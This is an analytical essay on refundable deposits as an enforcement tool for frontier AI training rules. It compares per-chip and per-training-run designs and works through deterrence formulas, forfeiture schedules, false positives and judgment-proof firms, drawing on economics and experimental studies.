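# Refundable deposits for frontier AI training: compliance, cost and entry by new firms

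## What is a deposit scheme for frontier AI training?

A deposit scheme for frontier AI training is a way of enforcing rules on the companies that build the most capable AI models. A developer, or whoever buys the computer chips the developer uses, pays money in advance and gets it back if it follows the rules. If a regulator establishes that the payer broke the rules, the regulator keeps some or all of the money, which is called forfeiture.

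Little has been written about deposit schemes for frontier AI training. In the blog post *OHGOOD*, Adam Jones (2024) worked out a version for the narrower purpose of making the owners of AI chips keep an official record of who owns what. Extending his proposal to enforce rules about training itself raises problems that his version avoids.

### Training runs and the chips behind them

To train a model, a developer runs huge amounts of data through it and adjusts its internal numbers, the weights, until its output improves. A frontier training run produces a model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so legislators usually apply their rules when training uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations, called a compute threshold. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from U.S. Representative Jay Obernolte, sets the threshold at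 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and counts the developer's later fine-tuning towards the total. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* gives the same figure for recent state laws and for another federal draft, the Great American AI Act.

The H100, an AI chip from Nvidia, costs about $40,000 according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. At its peak it performs around 10^15 operations a second. If a developer gets 40% of that in practice, a single H100 would need about 8,000 years to reach 10^26 operations. Finishing in three months would take about 32,000 of them, costing roughly $1.3 billion. Newer chips are faster, but a developer would still need thousands. Using many ordinary consumer chips instead doesn't solve the problem, because delays in passing data between them and limits on their memory make each one far less useful than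 its raw speed suggests.

Regulators look to chips in large part because the other main ingredients of a model, data and algorithms, are hard to track. As Jones points out, anyone can download Common Crawl, a collection of 250 billion web pages, and researchers publish key algorithms in journals. Chips are physical and expensive. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What role can compute play in AI governance* lists four properties that make large-scale computing power governable: outsiders can detect it, suppliers can deny it to people, officials can count it, and very few firms supply it. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* finds that a handful of actors, often just one, dominate chip design, the making of fabrication equipment and fabrication itself. At the other end of the supply chain, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*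 (2025) argues that international rules could concentrate on five to ten very large companies.

All of this assumes, as that paper states openly, that progress will keep depending heavily on more computing power. Jones thinks it unlikely but possible that better algorithms will one day let many more people train dangerous models. A milder form of the problem could also arise without a breakthrough, if a developer with efficient methods trains a frontier model in a run that stays below the legal threshold. A rule that starts at the threshold would not cover that run.

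### How a deposit differs from its neighbours

A deposit (D) is the payer's own money, and its return depends on the payer's conduct. A payer never recovers a tax, however well it behaves. The regulator also keeps a licence fee, which pays for permission to operate or for the regulator's work. For example, *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that developers will pay an assessment fee to register under New York's RAISE Act, a state law on frontier developers.

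A regulator imposes a fine after the violation, so it has to collect the money from a company that may fight the claim or have run out of money. With a surety bond, a third party promises to pay if the bond's buyer breaks its obligations. The buyer pays a premium for this and often has to post collateral. Insurance covers losses from specified events and can pay out even if nobody broke a rule. Regulators call deposits, bonds, letters of credit and insurance "financial assurance" when they require them in advance.

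Two features of the deposit matter more than the labels. The regulator already holds the money when a dispute begins, and a payer who complies loses only the cost of having the money tied up.

### Jones's deposit on chips

The proposal is part of a larger plan. Jones wants an international non-profit body, the Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database, to run a chip register that records who owns or controls each advanced AI chip. Manufacturers would report the identifier of every new chip. Ideally, both the buyer and the seller would report each sale within about a week. Cloud companies would record who rents their chips, and owners would report chips they destroy or lose.

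A register like this is of little use if owners ignore it, so he considers four ways to make them comply. Countries could sign a treaty. The industry could cut off chip supplies to organisations with bad records, much as sanctions do. National regulators could investigate and impose fines, or there could be a deposit.

When a company produces a new chip, it would pay a refundable deposit of, say, 5% of the chip's cost. Whoever owns the chip afterwards would get the money back in instalments, such as five equal payments over the next five years. Jones offers these numbers only as illustrations.

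For a $40,000 chip, the deposit is $2,000, returned to the chip's registered owner at $400 a year. The manufacturer pays the deposit but gets none of it back once it sells the chip, so it presumably adds the $2,000 to its price; Jones himself expects buyers to need more capital. If the first buyer sells the chip after two years, it will have collected $800, and the other $1,200 goes to the next owner, provided that owner is registered. A buyer who wants to hold the chip in secret forgoes the $1,200 and will therefore offer the seller less.

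The amount at stake also shrinks with each payment. After four payments, only $400 of the original $2,000 remains, which is a weak incentive to keep accurate records. This is acceptable if an older chip has lost most of its value for training, and Jones wants the schedule to last as long as the chip is relevant to training. But five years is too short if old chips stay useful for longer than expected.

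Inspectors would check random samples of the register. Owners of batches of chips with inaccurate entries would lose part of the deposit, though he doesn't say how much. Unclaimed deposits would serve as a second check. If nobody claims the $400 refund on each of a thousand chips, something has probably happened to those chips, and the authorities can start with the last organisation known to have controlled them. This second check costs almost nothing to run, but only an inspection would catch an owner who keeps claiming the refunds while secretly letting somebody else use the chips.

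### Where in the supply chain to collect

Jones argues that a deposit is potentially easier to set up than a treaty or a network of national enforcers, because it needs cooperation at only one stage of the supply chain. If the few companies that produce advanced chips pay in, every new chip has a deposit on it from the start, wherever it ends up. A treaty would need the agreement of all the countries where people trade or use chips.

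He is right about collection, but less clearly right about the rest. Somebody still has to inspect data centres and pay refunds to owners around the world, and he concedes elsewhere in the post that inspections might mean operating in many countries. The deposit gives the register's staff some leverage, since they could withhold refunds from an owner who turns inspectors away. But $2,000 a chip won't persuade a government that wants to keep inspectors out.

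Deposits could also be collected from cloud companies or developers. GovAI finds the supply chain significantly concentrated among cloud companies too, though less so than in chip design and fabrication. A cloud company knows its customers and can see roughly how much computing each one uses, which a chip manufacturer can't. There are few developers at the frontier, and only they know what they are training. Almost nothing would escape collection from manufacturers, but collecting closer to the developer would make the payer someone with some control over the conduct the rule is about. Collecting from manufacturers looks best for a rule about registration, but it is a much less obvious choice for a rule about training.

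Collecting the deposit on chips also requires a definition of which chips count, and manufacturers can design chips that fall just outside it. Jones recalls that in 2023 Nvidia developed the H800 and H20 to work around US export controls. A refundable 5% deposit is a far lighter burden than an export ban, so manufacturers should have less incentive to avoid it, though that incentive would grow with the size of the deposit.

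He says the deposit should be high enough to encourage compliance but low enough not to add too much to the cost of chips, and warns that the extra capital required could put off new firms. The deterrent effect of a given deposit also depends on the chance of detection and on what the owner would gain by cheating.

Jones's scheme enforces only registration. A company that kept accurate records could break safety rules when training a model and still collect all five refund instalments on every chip. Jones imagines that the organisation might later check training runs against future rules by inspecting snapshots of a model's weights saved during training, but he doesn't tie the deposit to those checks.

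### Two ways to extend it to training rules

A deposit could enforce training rules in two ways. It could stay attached to the chip, with more grounds for forfeiting the money, or it could be attached to the training run instead. Both options go beyond Jones's post, and the table shows one reasonable way to fill in the details.

| | Deposit per chip | Deposit per training run |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The manufacturer, at production. The cost passes to the first buyer, and the right to the refund moves with the chip. | The developer, before it starts a run above the compute threshold. |
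| What triggers forfeiture | A finding that the owner, or a customer renting the chip, used it in a run that broke a training rule. False register entries still count as well. | A finding that the developer broke a rule attached to that run, for example by understating its size or skipping a required risk assessment. |
| When the money comes back | In yearly instalments over the years when the chip matters for training. | After the run, once an auditor has confirmed compliance and a waiting period has passed. |

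The advantage of a deposit per chip is that the regulator holds the money before anyone decides to train a model, so a developer that hides a run still has something to lose. The drawback is that the deposit depends on the hardware, regardless of how dangerous its use is. A chip used only to answer customers' questions with a finished model carries the same deposit as one that trains frontier models. At 5%, the deposit on 32,000 H100s is $64 million, whether the owner uses them for a risky training run or for weather forecasts. And if forfeiture reaches only the chips in the offending run, a developer can limit its losses by using old ones. Once four of the five instalments have been refunded, the same 32,000 chips put only $12.8 million at risk. Letting the regulator take the deposits on all of a violator's chips would fix that, but it would penalise large owners more heavily for the same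 offence.

Renting adds a further complication, because many developers train on chips that belong to cloud companies. As of 2024, according to Jones, OpenAI rented from Microsoft, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Under a deposit per chip, the cloud company would lose money if its customer broke the rules. It would probably make the customer liable for the loss in the rental contract or ask the customer for a second deposit. It would also have a reason to monitor what its customers train, which a regulator might welcome.

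If a deposit is due before each training run, the company that makes the decisions about the run pays it, regardless of who owns the chips, and the regulator can set the amount to suit the run. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) would also have placed requirements on a developer before it began to train a covered model, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

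A developer that plans to break the rules has an incentive not to announce its training run, because it then pays no deposit. So a deposit per run only works alongside an independent way to detect large runs, such as a chip register or reports from cloud companies. A cloud company could, for instance, ask for proof of the deposit before renting thousands of chips to one customer. This step has some precedent, since SB 1047 would have put obligations on providers of computing power as well as on developers, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

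The date of return is harder to choose for training runs than for chips. The FRONTIER Act counts fine-tuning and other substantial modification towards the same total, so a run defined that way has no clear end. Evidence of a violation may also emerge long after the model is in use. Returning the money early lets a developer conceal a problem until the refund arrives, but holding it for years raises costs for honest developers.

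A regulator could combine the two, with a small deposit per chip to keep the register accurate and a larger deposit per training run to encourage compliance with the training rules. This may be more sensible than using either alone, since each covers the other's main gap.

### Other proposals, and the absence of a bill

In the most similar proposal in the AI literature, states would make the deposit. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One of the options they label speculative is an escrow, in which the US would hand money, other assets or computing resources to an independent third party and forfeit them if it broke its promise.

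Patell and Guest face the same problem with the date of return, since a state could wait until it had its assets back and then act. They suggest that the US could place a large number of AI chips in a jurisdiction over which it has little control and keep using them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the US broke its word. A deposit that the payer can keep using could stay in place indefinitely. Patell and Guest also worry that a sum that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that has acquired powerful AI. A developer that expects very large profits from its next model poses a similar problem on a smaller scale. Their remaining objection, that an aggressive state might take the escrow back by force, hardly applies to a company dealing with its own government.

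Two further proposals use the language of bonds for something other than a deposit on frontier AI training. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests "compute bonds" for AI agents that do business on their own account. An agent would put up computing time or credits and lose them if it violated a contract or dropped to a lower certification tier. The agent's developer would post nothing. The paper leaves the detailed design to future work.

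AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, in which investors put up money that pays for the damage if a defined AI disaster occurs. The developer pays the investors an estimated 10% to 14% of the sum each year, and regulators could require this cover for a licence. Because the collateral belongs to the investors and is paid out only after a disaster, a developer that broke a rule without causing one would lose no principal. Its yearly payment would rise, however, if its safety practices scored lower on an independent index.

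No known proposal sets out a refundable deposit or performance bond that AI developers would lose for breaking training rules, and no known bill requires one. CSIS compared nine frameworks for frontier AI, six of them state bills, up to June 2026. Their recurring obligations are to adopt and publish a safety framework and to assess and reduce risks. IAPP's *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) sorts state bills into twelve kinds of obligation, with no category for deposits, bonds or insurance. This is good evidence but not proof, because the IAPP files licensing under registration, so its tracker would not show a bond clause inside a licensing bill.

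When the bills use money to enforce compliance, they mostly do so through penalties after a violation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the draft Great American AI Act provides for penalties of up to $1 million a day. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes another 2026 federal bill, which would fine developers at least $100,000 a day for withholding required access to a model from the National Security Agency.

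Part of what a deposit scheme would need has nonetheless been proposed. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act would create a public federal registry of the larger frontier developers and make them disclose who ultimately owns them. A regulator could use that registry to decide whom to charge for a deposit per run. A deposit per chip would still need a register of chips, because the Act's registry would list companies.

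## When does the risk of losing a deposit make a developer obey?

A deposit changes a developer's behaviour only if breaking a rule puts the money at risk and the expected loss outweighs the gain. The simplest case is a developer that cares only about its expected profit. Real developers are more complicated, but most of the complications are corrections to the short formula for this simple case.

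### The basic condition

Suppose a developer has paid a deposit (D). It can obey a rule and get D back, or break the rule and gain something (g), such as the money saved by skipping a safety test or the value of releasing a model earlier. The detection probability (p) is the chance that the regulator finds the violation, proves it and takes the deposit. If the regulator finds 80% of violations but can prove only half of those, p is 40%.

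- A developer that obeys ends up with D.
- A developer that breaks the rule gains g for certain and keeps D with probability 1 − p. On average it ends up with g + (1 − p)D.
- Obeying is at least as good when D ≥ g + (1 − p)D, which simplifies to pD ≥ g.

The smallest deposit that deters a violation is g/p, where g is the developer's gain from the violation and p is the probability that the regulator catches it. For a gain of $10 million, the deposit must be at least $10 million if the regulator catches every violation, $20 million if it catches half of them, and $100 million if it catches a tenth.

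The carrying cost of the deposit doesn't affect whether the developer obeys, because the developer bears it either way. A fine of the same size would deter equally well, provided the developer could and would pay it. Only developers that have paid a deposit can lose it, so a deposit charged per training run can't deter a developer that hides its run.

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, applied this reasoning to officials who might take bribes. In Olken's (2017) version, from *Corruption Lecture*, a police officer or auditor earns a wage w and could earn v elsewhere. An official caught taking a bribe b loses the job and earns v instead. If an undetected official keeps both the wage and the bribe, staying honest earns at least as much on average when p(w − v) ≥ (1 − p)b, where p is the chance of detection. With a $10,000 bribe and a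 20% chance of detection, the job has to pay at least $40,000 more than the alternative.

The higher wage is expensive, but Becker and Stigler point out that the government can recover the cost by charging officials an entrance fee. The fee works as a deposit because the official pays it to get the job, earns it back through the higher wage, and loses the rest if dismissed.

In the bribery version, an official who gets caught loses the bribe, whereas the developer above keeps g even after forfeiting the deposit. If a regulator could also cancel the gain, for instance by making the developer withdraw the model, the deposit would only have to be (1 − p)g/p. This lowers the deposit from 2g to g when p is one half, but only from 10g to 9g when p is one tenth, so cancelling the gain reduces the deposit by a larger proportion when detection is more likely. A regulator can rarely cancel the whole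 gain, because a developer that withdraws a model keeps what it learned from training it.

### A cluster of 100,000 chips

At $40,000 each, 100,000 chips cost $4 billion, and the 5% deposit that Jones uses as an illustration comes to $200 million. If the developer owns the chips and a violation costs it everything still on deposit, then with p at one half the deposit deters gains of up to $100 million. Jones would return the money in five yearly instalments, so the deterrent shrinks with each repayment.

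| Refunds already paid | Deposit left | Largest gain deterred if p = 1/2 | Largest gain deterred if p = 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200 million | $100 million | $20 million |
| 1 | $160 million | $80 million | $16 million |
| 2 | $120 million | $60 million | $12 million |
| 3 | $80 million | $40 million | $8 million |
| 4 | $40 million | $20 million | $4 million |
| 5 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The decay matters most for rules that still apply late in a chip's life, such as rules about fine-tuning an existing model on older hardware or reporting accidents after release. A developer that can choose when to break such a rule has a reason to wait. When p is one half, a violation worth $50 million is unprofitable for the first three years and becomes profitable once the third refund arrives.

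The table also overstates the deterrent, because a developer can lose only the money still on deposit on the day of forfeiture. If a developer breaks a rule straight away and the regulator needs two years to prove it, the developer will already have received two refunds, leaving only $120 million to take. The regulator could freeze refunds as soon as it opens an investigation, but a developer whose violation nobody suspects yet would still receive them.

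The deterrent runs out completely only for a developer that stops buying chips. A developer that replaces 20,000 of its 100,000 chips every year has $120 million on deposit just after each purchase.

A regulator could also reverse the schedule. *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) studies games that repeat a known number of times. Everyone cheats in the last round because no later round remains in which to punish them. Players can foresee this, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. In the paper's solution, each player can deposit some money with a neutral intermediary after every round. The intermediary returns the whole sum at the end, unless the player has cheated. Nobody gets back more than they paid in, so the scheme needs no outside money. In the prisoner's dilemma, where both players do better by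 cooperating but each is tempted to cheat, two or three rounds can be enough to sustain cooperation.

They also find that posting all the money before play begins is the most expensive option, because the player gives it up earliest. For the 100,000 chips, the reversed schedule could mean paying in $40 million at the start of each of five years and getting all $200 million back at the end of the fifth. Jones's schedule ties up $200 million in the first year, then $160 million, $120 million, $80 million and $40 million. The reversed schedule ties up the same amounts in the opposite order, so it costs about the same to carry and has the most money at stake at the end.

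Under the reversed schedule, the deposit deters cheating least at the beginning, when only $40 million is at stake. In the games that Salizzoni and colleagues analyse, a player who cheats early also loses the others' future cooperation, and everybody sees every move, so p is effectively 1. A regulator can't rely on either condition, so it would need some other sanction in the first years, such as refusing permission for further runs. If the deposit were attached to chips, the yearly payments would also have to come from whoever owned the chips at the time, and the regulator would lose the convenience of collecting from a few manufacturers. The reversed schedule therefore works better for a deposit that the developer pays directly than for one attached to chips.

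### Taking part of the deposit, and repeated violations

Under Jones's proposal, the regulator would take only part of the deposit for inaccurate records. If it takes a share a, the condition becomes paD ≥ g. With a $200 million deposit, a p of one half and a share of 20%, the scheme deters violations that would gain the developer up to $20 million, compared with $100 million under full forfeiture.

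Partial forfeiture can also make repeated violations profitable when a single violation is not. Suppose that each violation is worth $18 million to the developer, that the regulator takes 20% of the remaining deposit each time it proves one, and that nobody tops the deposit up. One violation costs the developer $20 million on average, which is more than it gains. But each forfeiture shrinks the deposit and therefore the next penalty, so four violations bring in $72 million and cost about $69 million on average.

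Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, prove a general version of this for computing networks in which independent operators run AI models for paying customers. Each operator posts a stake, which works as a deposit. An operator can cheat by running a cheaper model than the one the customer paid for. To discourage this, the network reruns a random sample of requests and takes part of the stake if the answers don't match.

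The correction multiplies the required stake by 1 + δpa/(1 − δ), where δ is roughly the chance that the operator is still in business next round, p is the chance of a check and a is the forfeited share. With δ at 95%, checks on 1% of requests and a forfeited share of 20%, the factor is only 1.038, but it grows without limit as δ approaches 1. For a developer that makes one run a year, with δ at 90%, p at 50% and a forfeited share of 20%, the factor is 1.9, so its deposit would need to be almost twice as large as the one-violation formula implies.

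Shang and colleagues calculate from the published settings of three networks that all three pass the one-violation test, but that constant cheating would still increase an operator's profit. The increase would be 5.4% to 8.2% on EigenAI, 2.6% to 3.9% on VeriLLM and 1.5% to 2.5% on Sertn. These figures are calculations of what would pay, not records of operators cheating. Expelling operators whose stake falls below a minimum hardly helps, because the stake falls that low only after 9 to 44 detected cheats.

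The simplest remedy for an AI regulator is to make the developer restore the full deposit before its next run. Every violation then carries the same penalty, so the one-violation condition is enough again. Shang and colleagues use a more elaborate mechanism that checks suspicious operators more often, penalizes those with bad records more heavily, and keeps part of an operator's stake at risk for a time after it asks to leave. In their simulations, this cut the profit from cheating by 31% to 54% compared with simpler rules. The delay on leaving serves the same purpose as a waiting period before refunding a per-run deposit.

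### When the regulator takes money from an honest developer

Taking the whole deposit at the first proven violation would also solve the problem of repetition. When Shang and colleagues simulated full forfeiture, every cheating strategy did 84% to 87% worse than honesty, but honest operators were also wiped out whenever a check went wrong. Checks can go wrong because two computers running the same AI model can produce slightly different answers. The existing networks therefore take only part of the stake.

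Let q be the chance that a developer that obeys loses its deposit by mistake. Obeying now costs qD on average, so the condition for obeying becomes (p − q)D ≥ g. If p is 50% and q is 10%, the $200 million deposit deters violations that gain a developer up to $80 million, down from $100 million when there are no mistakes. A developer that obeys loses an average of $20 million.

*OVIG* (2026) describes a method for checking that a hired company carried out the AI training it was paid for. The company posts a deposit, and a committee checks randomly selected stretches of the training. The deposit can deter cheating only if the chance of catching a cheat is higher than the chance of wrongly rejecting honest work. If the two chances are equal, no deposit deters cheating, and a larger one only increases what honest companies stand to lose.

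Partial forfeiture keeps an honest developer from losing its whole deposit to one mistaken finding, which matters a great deal to a firm that a total loss would bankrupt. But it doesn't reduce the developer's expected loss if the regulator wants to keep the same deterrent. Suppose the regulator finds a violation with probability p when a developer has cheated and q when it has complied. To deter a gain g, the regulator must take g/(p − q) each time it finds a violation, so if it takes half as large a share, it must hold twice as large a deposit. The honest developer's expected loss remains qg/(p − q). The regulator can reduce that loss by judging violations more accurately. If g is $80 million and p is 50%, cutting q from 10% to 1% reduces the expected loss from $20 million to about $1.6 million.

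### Checking less and holding more

Because the smallest deposit that deters cheating is g/p, a regulator can in principle inspect less if it holds a larger deposit. Shi, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *AME*, quantify this tradeoff for a network that hires operators to train and run image models. In their simulations, computing costs an operator about 60% of its payment, and a cheat avoids about 80% of that cost, so cheating gains 48% of the payment. If the network checks 10% of tasks and takes the whole stake from anyone it catches, the stake must be at least 3.8 times the payment. This is 0.48 divided by 0.10, minus 1 because a cheat who gets caught also goes unpaid.

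Checking 20% of tasks lowers the required stake to 1.4 times the payment, and checking 5% raises it to 8.6 times. Some operators gain more from cheating than others, so a stake based on the average operator won't deter all of them. Across 50,000 random draws, Shi and colleagues find that a stake of seven times the payment is enough to deter cheating in over 99.9% of cases when the network checks 10% of tasks. In a second simulation with a lower effective rate of checking, it is enough in about 96% of cases.

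They also report that below 5% checking, even a stake of 15 times the payment can't reach 99% safety, and they call this region ungovernable. That label is too strong, because 15 was only the largest stake they simulated, and their formula gives a finite answer whenever p is above zero. Still, when checks are rare, the required deposit becomes so large that few firms could post it. *Quantum-Resilient Decentralized AI Economies* (2026) likewise finds, for another kind of network, that weak checking raises the required stake and so the barrier for honest participants.

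Reputation can partly substitute for a deposit. Shi and colleagues simulated 100 software agents that learned over 500 rounds whether cheating was profitable. With no checks or stakes, 1.2% of behaviour ended up honest. With a stake and a 10% rate of checking, the share was 89.1%. Adding a reputation score that affected future income raised it to 95.7%, about the same gain as raising the checking rate from 10% to 14%. A frontier developer also has a reputation with customers and governments, but a violation damages that reputation only if they hear about it and care.

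Whether a deposit makes a developer obey also depends on how checks lead to forfeiture. *EigenAI* (2026) describes "light audits", in which a few randomly selected machines rerun a past result, and full challenges, in which a committee reruns it and can take the operator's stake if at least two thirds of the committee agree. Light audits are cheap but can't take the stake themselves, so they raise the probability of forfeiture only if a bad result leads to a full challenge. An AI regulator's spot checks would have the same limitation if they didn't feed into a process that could end in forfeiture.

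Random checks make p unusually easy to calculate for these networks. *TAO* (2025), which describes a design for verifying neural network outputs, assumes in one example that a check misses 0.1% of the fraud it examines, so checking 5% of results gives a p of 4.995%. Rerunning one answer costs very little, but nobody can rerun a frontier training run that took months and more than a billion dollars of chips. Many training rules also call for judgements, such as whether a risk assessment was adequate. These numbers therefore don't apply to AI developers, though the trade-off between checking and the size of the deposit should.

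Taken to its limit, the formula implies that a regulator should make almost no inspections and require an enormous deposit. The simplest theory of deterring employee crime likewise implies little monitoring and large penalties, yet firms spend heavily on watching staff. In *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989) find the most plausible explanations to be legal limits on penalty clauses in contracts and the damage that harsh punishments do to morale.

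The legal explanation applies only partly to training deposits, because a statute can authorise penalties that a contract can't. The morale explanation has a rough equivalent, because a developer that could lose billions over an honest mistake has good reason to tell inspectors as little as possible. That would lower p and undo some of the benefit of the larger deposit.

### Very large gains, and managers who don't pay

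The gain from breaking a rule may be far larger than any deposit considered so far. Suppose a violation lets a developer release a much better model before its rivals, and being first is worth $5 billion. If p is one half, the deposit would have to be $10 billion to deter the violation, which is two and a half times the price of the 100,000-chip cluster. The $200 million deposit is 2% of that amount.

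Deposits can still work, because g is only what the violation adds, not the value of the whole model. A developer that skips a $10 million evaluation and releases its model a month early gains $10 million plus whatever the month is worth. If p is one half, a $200 million deposit deters this as long as the month is worth no more than $90 million. Deposits of this size look plausible for rules about records, reporting and routine tests. They look weak for a rule that would make a developer give up its lead, which is also the kind of rule a developer is most tempted to break.

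The condition also treats the company as a single person. Becker and Stigler's official decides whether to take the bribe and personally loses the job. In a company, the managers who decide may collect much of the gain and bear little of the loss. If a manager would receive 1% of the gain through her bonus and shares but bear only 0.1% of a forfeiture, perhaps because she expects to have left by then, the deposit has to be ten times larger to deter her. A $200 million deposit would then deter gains of up to $10 million instead of $100 million. A regulator could narrow this gap by making executives fund part of the deposit from their own deferred pay, which is closer to Becker and Stigler's original idea.

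The gain from skipping a costly test also depends on what rivals do. A developer has more to lose by running the test if it expects its competitors to skip it. If every developer expects the others to obey, the same deposit might be enough to make them all do so.

### What people do in laboratory experiments

Cherry and McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, studied groups of players who each chose how much to contribute to something that benefited everyone. Players first decided whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit. If enough of them joined, the agreement took effect, and members who contributed as promised got their deposits back. If too few joined, those who had paid a deposit got it back at once, and all players contributed whatever they liked.

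Groups came close to the best possible result when the agreement needed every player to join, but the deposits worked far less well, and sometimes did harm, when it needed only some of them. This is a warning for AI deposit schemes that cover only some frontier developers, whether because the others are abroad or because joining is voluntary. The warning is indirect because a national law could oblige every developer in the country to pay, while the players could stay out and still benefit from what the members contributed.

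In Cherry and McEvoy's follow-up, *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements*, even deposits too small to deter anyone helped players to cooperate, although the basic condition implies that a deposit below g/p should have no effect. Cherry and McEvoy attribute this to the deposit helping players to coordinate. That makes sense if many people are willing to contribute as long as others do, since paying a deposit voluntarily signals an intention to cooperate. A developer that pays because the law requires it sends no such signal, so a small compulsory deposit probably wouldn't have this benefit.

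*An experimental analysis of the effectiveness of an environmental assurance bonding system* (Cornwell and Costanza, 1994) came closer to the situation of a company. Its 36 volunteers played a total of 101 computer games in which they managed a simulated firm. They included staff of the US Environmental Protection Agency, and students and scientists in Maryland and Stockholm. Over the 60 simulated years of each game, the player decided how much to produce and how much to spend on reducing waste.

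In Cornwell and Costanza's game, the firm at first paid for environmental damage after causing it, and the charge varied at random to imitate uncertain detection and enforcement. At some point between years 20 and 40, the rules changed to require a bond equal to the worst damage the firm could cause. The firm got yearly refunds when the actual damage was lower, plus part of the interest. Players produced more than four times as much waste per unit of profit under the old rules as under the bond.

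The true effect is probably smaller. Even with nobody playing, the simulation scored about twice as well under the bond because of its starting conditions and the interest. Cornwell and Costanza subtracted this advantage before comparing the two systems, but the ratio between the remaining scores overstates the ratio between the full scores. Adding the advantage back at the middle of their fitted lines gives a ratio of a little under three to one.

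The bond rules also always came second. Players scored better the more games they played, so practice within a game may have helped too. The simulation also paused to announce the new rules, which gave players a moment to rethink. Cornwell and Costanza call their results preliminary.

They expected the bond's advantage to be greatest when charges were most uncertain, but found no significant difference. They suggest that one reason is that players never learned how uncertain the charges were. This leaves out the most important part of the problem for a deposit, because whether D is large enough depends on what developers believe about p.

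Experiments like these can show whether people respond to having money at stake in advance, and which rules about joining or refunds confuse them. A regulator can't use them to work out how large a deposit would stop a company from breaking a rule when doing so is worth $100 million to the company. Volunteers decide alone, within minutes, and risk little or nothing of their own, while a company's decision passes through managers, lawyers and a board, and the company can challenge a forfeiture in court.

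Using real managers would help with part of this. *Collective versus Random Fining* (Alpizar, Requate and Schram, 2004) reports an experiment on pollution fines that used managers and then repeated the same treatment with Costa Rican students, so their results can be compared. Managers were so scarce that each group had only two members. In a similar experiment on deposits, researchers could tell managers the exact value of p, vary it, and make some managers bear a share of the loss themselves.

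## What does a deposit add to fines, liability and insurance?

A fine deters a developer as much as a deposit of the same size does, if the developer can pay and the regulator can collect. The case for deposits therefore depends on how often those conditions fail, and for which firms. It also depends on the alternatives, because several other proposals would put developers' money at stake without requiring each developer to set aside cash.

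### Firms that cannot pay

Economists call a firm judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay the fines or damages it could owe. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) explains how this weakens deterrence. A person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because either would take everything. For the same reason, an electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

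Fines have the same limit. If F is the fine and A is the amount the regulator can collect when the case ends, a violator's expected loss is p times the smaller of F and A. Once F exceeds A, raising the fine does not increase that loss.

Suppose the fine is $200 million and a firm that breaks the rule has a one-in-two chance of being penalized. An incumbent with billions in the bank expects to lose $100 million by breaking the rule. A start-up that will have only $30 million left by the end of the case expects to lose $15 million, and raising the fine to $2 billion would not change that. If both firms had posted a $200 million deposit instead, each would expect to lose $100 million, which is the same as before for the incumbent but nearly seven times as much for the start-up.

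The start-up has to find the $200 million first, though. If it has the money at the outset, the deposit stops it from spending that money on chips and salaries before the regulator can claim it. If it doesn't, it has to raise more from investors, who then have more to lose if the firm breaks a rule. If investors refuse, it can't lawfully train a frontier model. So a deposit has the most extra effect on the firms it burdens most. Letting entrants pool their deposits would ease the burden, but mostly by putting less of each firm's own money at risk.

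Shavell saw a similar problem with minimum asset requirements, which he called "undiscriminating" about whom they keep out. In his example, a chemical plant could cause losses of several million dollars, but an accident is so unlikely that the expected loss is only about $100,000. Requiring the owner to have $2 million would exclude people who would gladly pay $100,000 to cover the risk they create.

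Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, proves that the best asset requirement is always lower than the harm a firm could cause. Firms whose assets nearly equal that harm already have nearly the right incentives, so letting them in does almost no damage on balance, and some of them are well worth having. He also finds that the state should set a requirement only if the average participant would gain less from the activity than the harm it would be expected to cause if it took no care.

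These results apply to a deposit to the extent that it keeps poor firms out. Shavell's main model assumes that each person's assets are fixed and that victims can collect all of them. In his closing comments, he adds that real firms can raise capital and can sometimes shield assets from liability, and that both are reasons for a higher requirement. They are also reasons to prefer a deposit to a simple asset test, because a firm could pass the test when it applies and move the money the next day.

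How many AI developers are judgment-proof depends on how much they might owe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) considers a liability of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it, since each has net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions. Several start-ups probably couldn't, because their main assets are algorithms and brands, which are hard to sell in a bankruptcy, and staff, who can leave. Whether OpenAI and Anthropic could pay depended on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster. xAI looked more likely to be able to pay, partly because of its owner's wealth and partly because it might own its chips, which creditors could seize.

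Trout's figures date from mid-2025 and are already old. Anthropic's share offering could be the largest ever and reportedly drew orders for six times the shares available, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. $20 billion is 100 times the $200 million deposit in the example, so only a small developer, or one that had spent nearly everything on its training run, would be unable to pay a fine of that size. Trout concludes, with some surprise, that the race for market share, underinvestment in safety research and overconfident founders are bigger problems for developers' incentives than judgment-proofness.

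### The fines in current AI rules

In the United States, the legal penalties for frontier developers are far smaller than the $200 million deposit in the example.

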